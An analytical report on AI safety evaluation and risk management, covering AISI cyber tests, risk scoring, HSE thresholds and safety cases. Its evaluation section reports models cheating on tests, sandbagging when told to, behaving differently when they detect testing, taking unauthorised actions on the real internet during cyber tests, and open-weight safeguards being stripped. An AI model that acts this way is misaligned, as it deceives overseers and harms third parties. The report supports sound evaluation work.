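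However, real networks are easier to attack in some ways. Zero Energy had no employees who might make mistakes and no forgotten old machines. Many organisations also have far weaker defences than the fictional company, so a model does not need to defeat the best-defended networks to do a lot of damage.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened", or may have given the model different amounts of computing power. The configuration error could also explain part of the difference,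 which AISI could check by correcting the error and running the test again. Until then, AISI's result is strong evidence of a big advance over GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same range, but weaker evidence that the Astra models can break into a well-defended company.

These results matter even though the public versions of the models have safeguards, because anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. Tests without safeguards therefore give defenders some warning of what attackers may soon be able to use.

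### From a test score to a risk

The government wrote in its press release that the trends report is not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". Risk depends on how severe and how probable the harm is, and a capability evaluation measures neither. To estimate the probability, an assessor would also need to know how many people want to cause the harm, how many can get past the safeguards, and how well the targets defend themselves.

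Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital computers, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. A new model raises that chance to 4% for anyone it helps. If safeguards prevent 950 of the 1,000 from getting its help, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 10 to 11.5. If safeguards prevent only half from getting it, the number rises to 25, even though the model is equally capable in both cases. A test can measure the fourfold improvement, but the other numbers have to come from police, intelligence services and security companies.

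The score can also be wrong, because it depends on how much computing the testers allow. Until recently this made little difference, according to AISI, because models got stuck early and extra computing didn't help. Newer models keep making progress when given more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that raising the limit changes both how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast frontier models seem to improve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate…* reports that extra computing raised success rates in this study by up to 25% across seven sets of tests.

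AISI measures time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. At the per-token price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which used 73.1 million tokens, this costs about $6. Most serious attackers would spend more. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for measuring the speed of progress, but it makes the time horizon a poor guide to what a model can do for someone with a larger budget.

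A model cheats if it takes a shortcut that the rules of a test exclude, which can make its score too high. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that models had cheated in all of AISI's capability evaluations, though AISI's summary elsewhere limits this to cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

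If a model seems to solve 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 14 of those 60, it may have the skill to solve only 46. Testers measuring one particular skill should subtract the 14. But attackers do not follow rules either, so the ability to find shortcuts can itself be dangerous if those shortcuts would exist outside the test. A shortcut that works only because of a mistake in AISI's software is weak evidence that the model could attack a hospital.

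Models could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on what models wrote while working, so it could have missed sandbagging that left no trace in the text.

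A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves a model has at least that much ability. Failure could be due to a poor scaffold, too little computing power or bad luck. This is a serious limitation because a developer who wants to call a model safe usually needs to show that it cannot do something dangerous. AISI has worked on safety cases intended to show this. There is good reason to believe a negative result if testers tried several scaffolds and much more computing power, and the model stopped improving long before it could do the task.

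### Keeping the tests themselves safe

Testing a capable model with realistic tools can also cause harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet during 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and made three changes, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access, which testers now have to justify instead of granting it by default. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block unauthorised actions during a test. It also reviewed its test designs, including whether an agent can solve each task without leaving the simulation. By 1 October AISI was able to resume most of its testing.

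These changes were overdue. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. The new controls could make some tests less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet. But avoiding danger to strangers matters more than a slightly higher score, and AISI can allow for the restriction when it interprets the results.

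The incident also drew attention to what models do without being asked, which capability evaluations do not measure. In September, AISI published a test of whether models take unauthorised actions in simulations. GPT-6 Astra took such actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Does testing a model reveal harm in use?

The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised a broader criticism in *Under the radar?* (2024). It accepts that evaluations are useful for exploring what a model can do, but argues that they cannot establish whether products built with it are safe for the public. The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. For example, two councils might use the same model, with the same test results, to answer tenants' questions about eviction. If one council's chatbot looks up the current rules and passes difficult cases to a housing officer, while the other's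 relies only on what the model learned in training, the second council's tenants are much more likely to miss a deadline.

This criticism is right about most everyday harms but applies less to the misuse that AISI mainly tests for. A criminal with access to a model could use it to attack a company even if no council or hospital had deployed it, so waiting for evidence of harm in use could mean waiting until an attack happens. Testing the model once before release is also far more efficient than having every customer test for the same dangerous ability.

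AISI has since done more work on how people use AI. In 2025, it outlined its research on societal resilience, which involves studying and addressing risks in real-world applications. In 2026, it published an analysis of what tasks AI agents perform, based on 177,000 agent tools, and a pilot study of how much AI helps workers with common tasks. It also let models look for security problems in a version of its own computing platform, and fixed several real ones that they found.

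In experiments with models instructed to persuade people on political issues, AISI found that larger models were more persuasive, and that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. To find out whether chatbots mislead voters in practice, AISI also surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and ran two randomised trials. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research the 2024 election in the week before it. In the trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet themselves, and their belief in misinformation fell by about the same amount.

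The two studies are compatible because the first measured what a model can do when someone wants it to persuade, and the second measured what happens when people ask it for information. Together they support the Ada Lovelace Institute's point that a model's abilities alone do not determine its effects. They also show that AISI can study those effects by recruiting real users. AISI acknowledges, however, that other researchers have found that AI can increase belief in misinformation.

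Emotional dependence would be even harder to detect by testing only a model. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When a companion chatbot temporarily stopped working, posts in an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. Forum members are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so the posts cannot show how common dependence is. Researchers could, however, look for the same harm in a larger group.

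Most of this work still concerns large populations or types of tools. An analysis of agent tools, for instance, can show that more agents are able to transfer money, but not how often they send it to the wrong person or whether the customer gets it back. To learn that, AISI would need error and complaint records from the banks and companies that use the agents.

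## Deciding how much risk is too much

AISI can measure how well a model attacks a network, and a council can list the people its housing software might harm. To decide whether to go ahead, both also need a way to compare harms and a limit on how much harm is acceptable. Rights assessors have mostly tried to do this with scores, while safety regulators and frontier AI companies use thresholds.

### A risk index for human rights

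In the Turing's 2021 proposal for HUDERIA, Leslie and colleagues gave project teams a formula. A team rates the gravity and likelihood of each possible harm from 1 to 4.

| Score | Gravity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate or minor: no significant or even temporary loss of dignity, autonomy or integrity | Unlikely |
| 2 | Serious: a temporary loss | Possible |
| 3 | Critical: a significant and lasting loss | Likely |
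| 4 | Catastrophic: for example death, irreversible injury or loss of liberty | Very likely |

The team then adds a score for the number of people affected: 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than that. The risk index is the sum:

risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

A harm's risk score runs from 2.5 to 10. A score of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

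The council's waiting list has 8,000 households, or perhaps 18,000 people, so the housing tool scores 1 for the number affected. Suppose the team rates a grave harm that is rare and a mild one that is widespread.

| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has fled a violent partner ranks too low, stays in danger and is killed | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 (moderate) |
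| Large families wait about two weeks longer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 (moderate) |

A killing and a two-week delay get the same score because three extra points for likelihood make up for three fewer for gravity. Leslie and colleagues add the scores because they consider the categories roughly logarithmic. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying gravity by likelihood. But the team chooses between words that have no fixed numerical values. If "unlikely" means 1% and "very likely" means 90%, the equal scores imply that a death is 90 times as bad as a two-week wait. Hardly anyone on the team would agree with that, but they could easily fill in the form without noticing the implication.

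The score for people affected can't change the order of a system's harms, because it counts everyone the system could affect if the project grows as planned, whichever harm is being scored. The delay would affect about 900 families and the killing would affect one person, but both harms score 1.

The formula does have some caution built in. A catastrophic harm always scores at least 5.5, so it can never count as a low risk. A team that rates a harm as unlikely but still gets a moderate or high index should ask experts and stakeholders to confirm that the harm is unlikely. The council would therefore have to check its estimate of how likely the killing was. Leslie and colleagues also meant the index only as a first guide to how much further work a system needs. In the full impact assessment, severity comes first and likelihood plays a secondary role or none, in line with UN guidance on human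 rights.

In one of their examples, they mistakenly rate a likely, serious harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people as "high risk". The formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

The adopted HUDERIA text has no formula, and the Council of Europe leaves users to choose their own method. This lets a local council adopt a rule that no score can override, such as "if anyone could die, talk to the people at risk before going further". It also avoids making rough guesses look precise. But outsiders can check a published formula, as the mistaken example shows, and if each team makes up its own method, nobody can compare two councils' results. The best compromise would be for a government to publish a few fixed rules for grave harms and leave the rest to judgement.

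### Faults of risk matrices

The Council of Europe allows several methods, including a risk matrix, which is a table with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations use matrices to assess risks ranging from terrorism to road building, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

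Suppose the hospital with the X-ray software uses a simple matrix. A fault is "likely" if it has at least a 10% chance of happening in a year, and "major" if it would harm more than 10 patients. Faults that are both likely and major get a high rating, those that are neither get a low one, and the rest are medium.

| Fault | Chance in a year | Patients harmed | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
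| The software misreads every image from a new scanner | 9% | 1,000 | 90 | Medium |
| A server failure delays one evening's X-rays | 10% | 11 | 1.1 | High |
| Someone attaches an X-ray to the wrong record | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | Medium |

The scanner fault and the wrong record have the same rating, although the scanner fault's expected harm is 900 times as great. The server failure is rated higher than both, although its expected harm is about one-eightieth of the scanner fault's. A hospital that fixed problems in order of rating would therefore start with the server.

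More rows and columns would reduce such errors, but nearly equal probabilities could still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Matrices do worst when frequent harms are mild and severe ones are rare, and Cox found that they can then be worse than choosing at random. Many lists of risks fit this pattern, because organisations have usually already acted on hazards that are both severe and frequent.

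*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The hospital might write that the scanner fault would harm between 200 and 3,000 patients, with a probability of 2% to 15%. This is more informative than "medium" and shows how uncertain the hospital is. The method works well for faults that someone can count or test. The team would have to invent the range for a harm that nobody has seen, although an invented range is still easier to challenge than a colour on a matrix.

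Leslie and colleagues knew of these criticisms and cite both Cox and Krisper. They reply that they tested the index for such problems and that stakeholders would later correct coarse results. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but it does not help a council that builds its own matrix under the adopted text without consulting anyone.

### Ranking harms without trading rights

Many human rights lawyers would object even to a perfect formula, because a right is supposed to protect a person even when violating it would be convenient for others. Leslie and colleagues partly agree. They write that nobody can reduce human rights risks to a cost-benefit analysis, and that rights have no fixed order of priority. Yet they ask teams to score the gravity of harms to rights and add up the results.

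The usual reply is that some ranking is unavoidable when resources are limited. If the council has one analyst and two faults to fix, the analyst has to start with one. Starting with the danger to people who have fled violence means only that the other fault can wait longer, not that it is acceptable.

This justifies prioritising repairs, but not using the tool before the analyst has finished. The council can keep ranking applications by hand in the meantime, so a lack of staff does not force it to accept either fault. But ranking by hand could be worse if, of the 60 households that have fled violence, officers rank 20 too low and the tool ranks only 15 too low. If the council switches to the tool for that reason, it is comparing two risks to the same right, which is easier to defend than weighing the safety of 15 households against faster service for everyone else. It should still check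 whether the tool puts different households at risk, because a lower total does not help a household that the tool ranks too low but officers would have ranked correctly.

### Tolerable risk in British safety regulation

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets an upper limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and allows trade-offs below it. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes three principles that regulators use. Under an equity-based principle, everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Under a utility-based principle, the regulator compares what a precaution costs with what it achieves. Under a technology-based principle, companies must use the best controls available.

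HSE considers equity, utility and technology each inadequate as the only criterion. Regulators who rely on equity tend to focus on unrealistic worst cases, while utility sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. If regulators considered only the best technology, furniture makers might have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

HSE therefore divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. In between, a risk is tolerable if the people responsible have made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

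| Yearly risk | Upper limit | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | No figure |

The limits go back to a public inquiry into the nuclear power station Sizewell B. According to HSE's later document on nuclear risk, the inquiry's 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, informed by public opinion. HSE has since extended the framework to other industries. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on ALARP but did not intend to change the principles.

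Whether the X-ray software falls within these limits depends on whose risk the assessor calculates. HSE did not write the limits for clinical care, so this example only borrows its figures. The software harms two patients a year. If one in ten such patients dies, it causes 0.2 deaths a year. Averaged over 20,000 patients, the risk of death is 1 in 100,000, which is within the tolerable region. But a delay endangers only the 200 patients with an urgent condition. Their risk is 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public.

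HSE deals with this by assessing the risk to several "hypothetical persons", including some who are especially exposed or vulnerable. For a nuclear plant, one might be a child who is always at home in the nearest house. The hospital should likewise calculate the risk for a patient with a collapsed lung. It would also need to know how many urgent patients died when radiologists read the X-rays in order of arrival. If more died under that system, applying the limit without considering the old risk would rule out an improvement.

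Suppose there were more, and the hospital kept the software. It would then have to reduce the remaining risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Having a radiologist glance at every image within four hours would cost £400,000 a year and prevent 0.15 deaths. If the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £300,000. The hospital would reject the precaution in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but would probably have to adopt it under ALARP, because a cost one-third higher than the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

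In practice, HSE's decisions seldom depend on the upper limits. The yearly risk of death in construction in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their estimated risk. It also acts on some risks that are very low on average. The public's yearly risk of dying from the domestic use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million in the late 1990s, but HSE still took action against landlords who endangered their tenants, often young people, by skipping safety checks.

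HSE calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses them. An AI developer that copied the three figures without the duties that go with them would leave out the more important part of the system.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must take further safety measures. One example is the ability to attack a well-defended network without help. Risk thresholds, like those in HSE's table, instead limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify models that need closer attention. Computing is easy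 to measure but a very rough guide to danger, so it is suitable only as a first filter.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from GovAI, argue for using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters to society is how likely a model is to cause harm, and how much. A limit on risk addresses this directly.
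2. Capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who misuses the model and how well society defends itself.
3. A company that sets capability thresholds without considering risk may therefore be too strict about one danger and too lenient about another.
4. Estimates of the risk from frontier models are still very unreliable, whereas capability tests are much less uncertain.
5. Companies should therefore define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide whether to train or release a model.

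The link between the two is a risk model, which describes the steps from a capability to a harm. Suppose again that 1,000 people a year try to break into hospital computers, each with a 1% chance of success, and that safeguards stop all but 50 of them from getting a model's help. A regulator decides that a new model may add at most two successful attacks a year. If *p* is the chance of success with the model's help, then

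50 × (*p* − 1%) ≤ 2, so *p* ≤ 5%

A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if it would give these attackers a 5% chance of success. Testers would still have to work out which score on a cyber range corresponds to that chance. A company whose model exceeds the threshold could hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards so that fewer than 50 attackers get help.

The example also shows the argument's main weakness, which is that a capability threshold can look solid but still depend on an unreliable estimate. If there are really 5,000 attackers and 250 of them get past the safeguards, the threshold falls from 5% to 1.8%. Koessler and colleagues accept this weakness, so they want risk thresholds only to inform decisions until estimates improve.

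Their approach is still better than choosing a capability threshold by intuition, which also depends on a guess about the number of attackers, but an unwritten one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after it has spent heavily on the model. Testers can then check each new model against the threshold without estimating everything again.

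Companies could still manipulate the estimates, since a lower estimate allows a more capable model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that separate assessors estimate each step. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps someone plan it, and another how much it helps them obtain the material. This makes it harder for any one person to manipulate the result. But if five assessors each put the probability of their step 20% too low, the final estimate is about a third of what it should be, because 0.8 to the power of five is about 0.33. Splitting up the estimate works only if at least some of the assessors have no reason to please the company.

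Another objection is that a frontier model, like electricity, has countless effects that its developer can neither foresee nor prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can limit a threshold to certain harms, for instance by including attacks by criminals using the model and excluding job losses. This makes the threshold workable, but a model can then stay below every risk threshold and still do a lot of damage.

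To set a limit on acceptable risk, regulators have looked at risks people already accept, such as driving, or weighed costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied other industries. This has produced some agreement on the risk to an individual, commonly set at 1 in a million a year, but none on disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the limit. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee called for a definition of acceptable risk.

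### What companies have done since 2024

Companies have been slow to define how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether they do so. One developer scored 4% for this. Its cyber threshold referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without defining "severe", and it promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without saying what that was. It had no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model might pursue aims its makers did not intend. The evaluators recommended stating a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk, with severity measured, for example, in lives lost or economic damage.

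In April 2026, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues still listed this as unsolved in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They found that developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of limits on risk. Even when a policy describes a possible disaster, it often neglects the circumstances that would make the disaster more or less likely.

Ziosi and colleagues also identify a problem with "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. Developers use different baselines, including the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If a rule allows each new model to add up to two successful hospital attacks a year compared with the one before, ten releases could raise the yearly number from 10 to 30 without any company breaking the rule.

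Koessler and colleagues had already recognised that comparing a model with competitors' expected models could let every company justify recklessness by pointing to the others. The simplest remedy would be to fix the baseline to a particular year and also limit the total risk from all companies. A company could reasonably object that it can't control its competitors, so only a regulator could enforce that limit.

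Capability thresholds work even less well for rights. A more capable model might rank people who have fled violence just as badly as the housing tool does. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and deception, while others doubt that anyone can translate such harms into the terms of risk management. Discrimination can be translated at least in part. The council could limit how much more often the tool ranks these households too low than it does others, and measure the difference every month, but it could not set and measure a similar limit for the loss of dignity in being judged by a machine.

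### Harms with no accident record

HSE's limits are easiest to apply where there have been enough accidents to count. For a new kind of disaster there are none, and a short period without accidents proves very little. As a rule of thumb, if there has been no accident in *n* years, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly probability is below 3/*n*. Showing from experience alone that it is below 1 in 5,000 would take 15,000 years of operation without an accident. Even with 100 similar models in use at once, that would take 150 years, and developers replace their models every few months.

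Nuclear engineers have never had a long record of disasters to work from, so they estimate the probability of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they can test separately. A frontier model has no such parts, and the people who misuse it can change their methods when a defence works. An estimate for a reactor is therefore much better founded than one for an AI-assisted attack, even if both come out as 1 in 5,000.

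The limit for individuals can also be badly misleading for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people in Britain. That is an expected 50 deaths a year, which in a population of 70 million puts each person's risk at about 1 in 1.4 million, a level HSE would call broadly acceptable. Yet the annual chance of a disaster killing 50 or more people is 1 in 100, which is 50 times the limit for a major industrial site. Anyone who applies HSE's figures to frontier models should therefore use the limit for disasters. HSE derived that limit from a group of industrial plants on the Thames and warns that it may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam. A regulator would have to justify a figure for AI separately.

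When a hazard is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment, HSE does not accept a lack of proof as an excuse for inaction if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur. That reason can come from a sound theory or a similarity to known hazards, so precautions can be taken before anyone is harmed. Assessors construct credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one depending on how uncertain they are, and choose precautions as if the scenario could happen. A model that breaks into a simulated company network would seem to meet the "good reason" test.

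The regulation of dangerous chemicals is probably a better precedent for AI than the limits on deaths. *Reducing risks, protecting people* explains that HSE often cannot tell how likely a given amount of a substance is to make a worker ill, so it limited the concentration in the air, which anyone can measure. Where there seemed to be a safe level, scientists found the highest dose with no observed harm and applied a safety factor. Where they could not identify a safe level, as with many substances that cause cancer, the limit was the lowest level reasonably practicable for the most difficult kind of work. A committee that included employers and workers' representatives then weighed the health risks against the cost.

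A capability threshold could work in the same way. If experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can complete a certain attack, the threshold could be set at a much easier attack. This margin would allow for poor testing and for improvements that attackers make later. Koessler and colleagues' risk models could help to decide how large the margin should be. Unlike a chemical, a model can become more dangerous when somebody writes better software for it, so regulators would have to review an AI threshold far more often.

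HSE has also banned a few substances because it could not find any controls it trusted. One is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily. A comparable case in AI would be an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities, because nobody could recall the downloaded copies. If such a model could credibly cause mass deaths, promises of better monitoring after release should count for very little.

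HSE gives few numbers for harms other than death, and none for discrimination or lost privacy. But its rule that companies must follow good practice whatever their estimates show can be applied to AI without such numbers. HSE's inspectors already treat AI as one more thing employers have to manage, according to the minutes of its January board meeting (HSE, 2026). The council can have an officer read every housing application that mentions violence without knowing the exact probability of a killing. However, good practice for AI is still developing, and for the most capable models much of it comes from the companies that would have to follow it.

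## Arguing that a system is safe enough

HSE sets limits on tolerable risk, but someone still has to show that a particular system stays within them. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, operators do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

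In a safety case, whoever wants to use a system must show that it is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against them. A hospital that cannot show that its X-ray software works well enough on night shifts should not use it at night, even if nobody has shown that it works badly. In a capability evaluation, by contrast, testers look for danger, and a company can treat a lack of findings as permission to release its model.

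### Claims, arguments and evidence

Authors usually draw a safety case as a tree, with a broad claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes two common notations. Claims Arguments Evidence has the three components it is named after. Goal Structuring Notation has six kinds of box, for goals, strategies, solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications, and two kinds of connector between them. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

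A small case for the hospital's X-ray software might have six nodes.

| Node | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top claim | The software is safe enough to sort chest X-rays at this hospital |
| 2 | Claim supporting 1 | It puts no more than 5% of urgent X-rays at the back of the queue |
| 3 | Claim supporting 1 | A radiologist looks at every image within four hours, including at night |
| 4 | Evidence for 2 | In a test on 5,000 old X-rays, it misplaced 2 of the 50 urgent ones |
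| 5 | Evidence for 3 | The image viewer's time stamps for the last three months |
| 6 | Side-claim for the step from 4 to 2 | The old X-rays resemble the ones this hospital takes |

The step from node 1 to nodes 2 and 3 is a decomposition, which splits a claim into parts. The step from node 2 to node 4 is a substitution, because the hospital wants to know about future X-rays but can only test the system on old ones. A substitution needs a side-claim to justify it, but the side-claim here, node 6, has no evidence beneath it. If the developer collected the old X-rays at two hospitals with newer scanners, the test results might not apply to this hospital's X-rays. In an ordinary report, a reader impressed by a test on 5,000 images could easily miss this problem.

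The test also included too few urgent images to measure the error rate precisely. The software misplaced two of 50, or 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 4%, it would take more than 1,000 urgent X-rays to show with the same confidence that it is below 5%, and this hospital takes 200 a year. No one has argued that nodes 2 and 3 together are enough to support node 1, and they may not be, because a patient with a collapsed lung may not be able to wait four hours.

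The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to overlook or explain away the rest. She thought analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues report a similar worry about frontier AI from the researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

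The usual remedy is to write the counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, into the case. A defeater for node 3 is that a time stamp shows only that somebody opened an image, and a tired radiologist might click through 40 in a minute. The hospital has to answer this, perhaps by hiding a few known emergencies among the images and counting how many the radiologist notices. This works well if the right people write the defeaters, because a manager who has already signed the contract will think of fewer than a radiologist who opposed it.

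### York's method for machine-learning components

The University of York's best-known method deals with the model inside a larger system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which a team carries out while developing the model. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument with its own evidence. Many of the guidance's examples concern a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians.

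In the first stage, scoping, the team works out which of the car's safety requirements depend on the model. For example, the model might have to identify the people on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away from it. If a separate radar can also stop the car, the team has less to prove about the model. A human driver who can take over may also help, but the team has to allow for people's tendency to trust automatic systems too much.

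The second stage turns this into measurable requirements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing them within five pixels of their true position, in all lighting the car will meet and whatever the person's posture. Experts or a simulator then check that a model meeting these requirements would make the car safe. The requirements have to be precise about mistakes, because some are more dangerous than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph.

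In the third stage, the team specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). They also cite a study of eye scans in which an AI model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussing it until they agreed, rather than by majority vote. The team withholds some of the data from the developers for later use.

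The fourth stage is training. The team records why it chose a type of model and its settings, tests several candidates and picks the one with the best balance of errors. In the fifth stage, verification, other people test the chosen model on the data the developers have never seen. They may also use mathematical proof, though its results can be hard to interpret. For example, a proof that the model's answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 does not establish much about whether the model will work in rain.

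In the last stage, deployment, the team installs the model, tests the whole car and monitors whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If the model has only been shown to work in daylight, for example, the car must detect when it gets dark and hand control back to the driver. The team also predicts the model's errors and designs the car to tolerate them. In one example, a model detects pedestrians correctly in 80% of camera frames, so the car uses the majority result from several frames.

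This example is too optimistic because it assumes that errors in the five frames are independent, in which case a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. A model that misses someone in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss them in the next four, so voting might hardly improve detection. A good safety case would list this as a defeater and include a test of how often the model misses the same person repeatedly.

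AMLAS suits models with a narrow task, because people can usually agree on the right answer. It also concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before use, and a chatbot that answers any question does not fit easily. The team has to take the acceptable level of risk from the safety requirements for the whole system, because AMLAS does not set it.

### Paper safety and the Nimrod Review

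Applying AMLAS produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence. Someone has to read them all and notice what is missing, or a company may end up with impressive documentation for a car that is unsafe.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

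The Nimrod case already had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. Independent review therefore protects against paper safety less well than it seems to. A reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence, access to the system and the authority to withhold approval. The simplest safeguard would have been a rule that nobody could sign the case while any serious hazard was still open.

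Haddon-Cave also proposed calling the documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for risks. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered the idea and rejected it. A new name alone would probably not have helped much, because people can fill in a risk case as carelessly as a safety case.

### From the component to the whole system

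A hospital's safety case for using an AI model can be flawed even if the safety case for the model itself is perfect. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines York's methods into one argument that is "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded". Balanced means that it treats safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity. Integrated means that it connects the ethical, social and technical parts. Grounded means that it follows established safety practice, such as taking more care where more is at stake.

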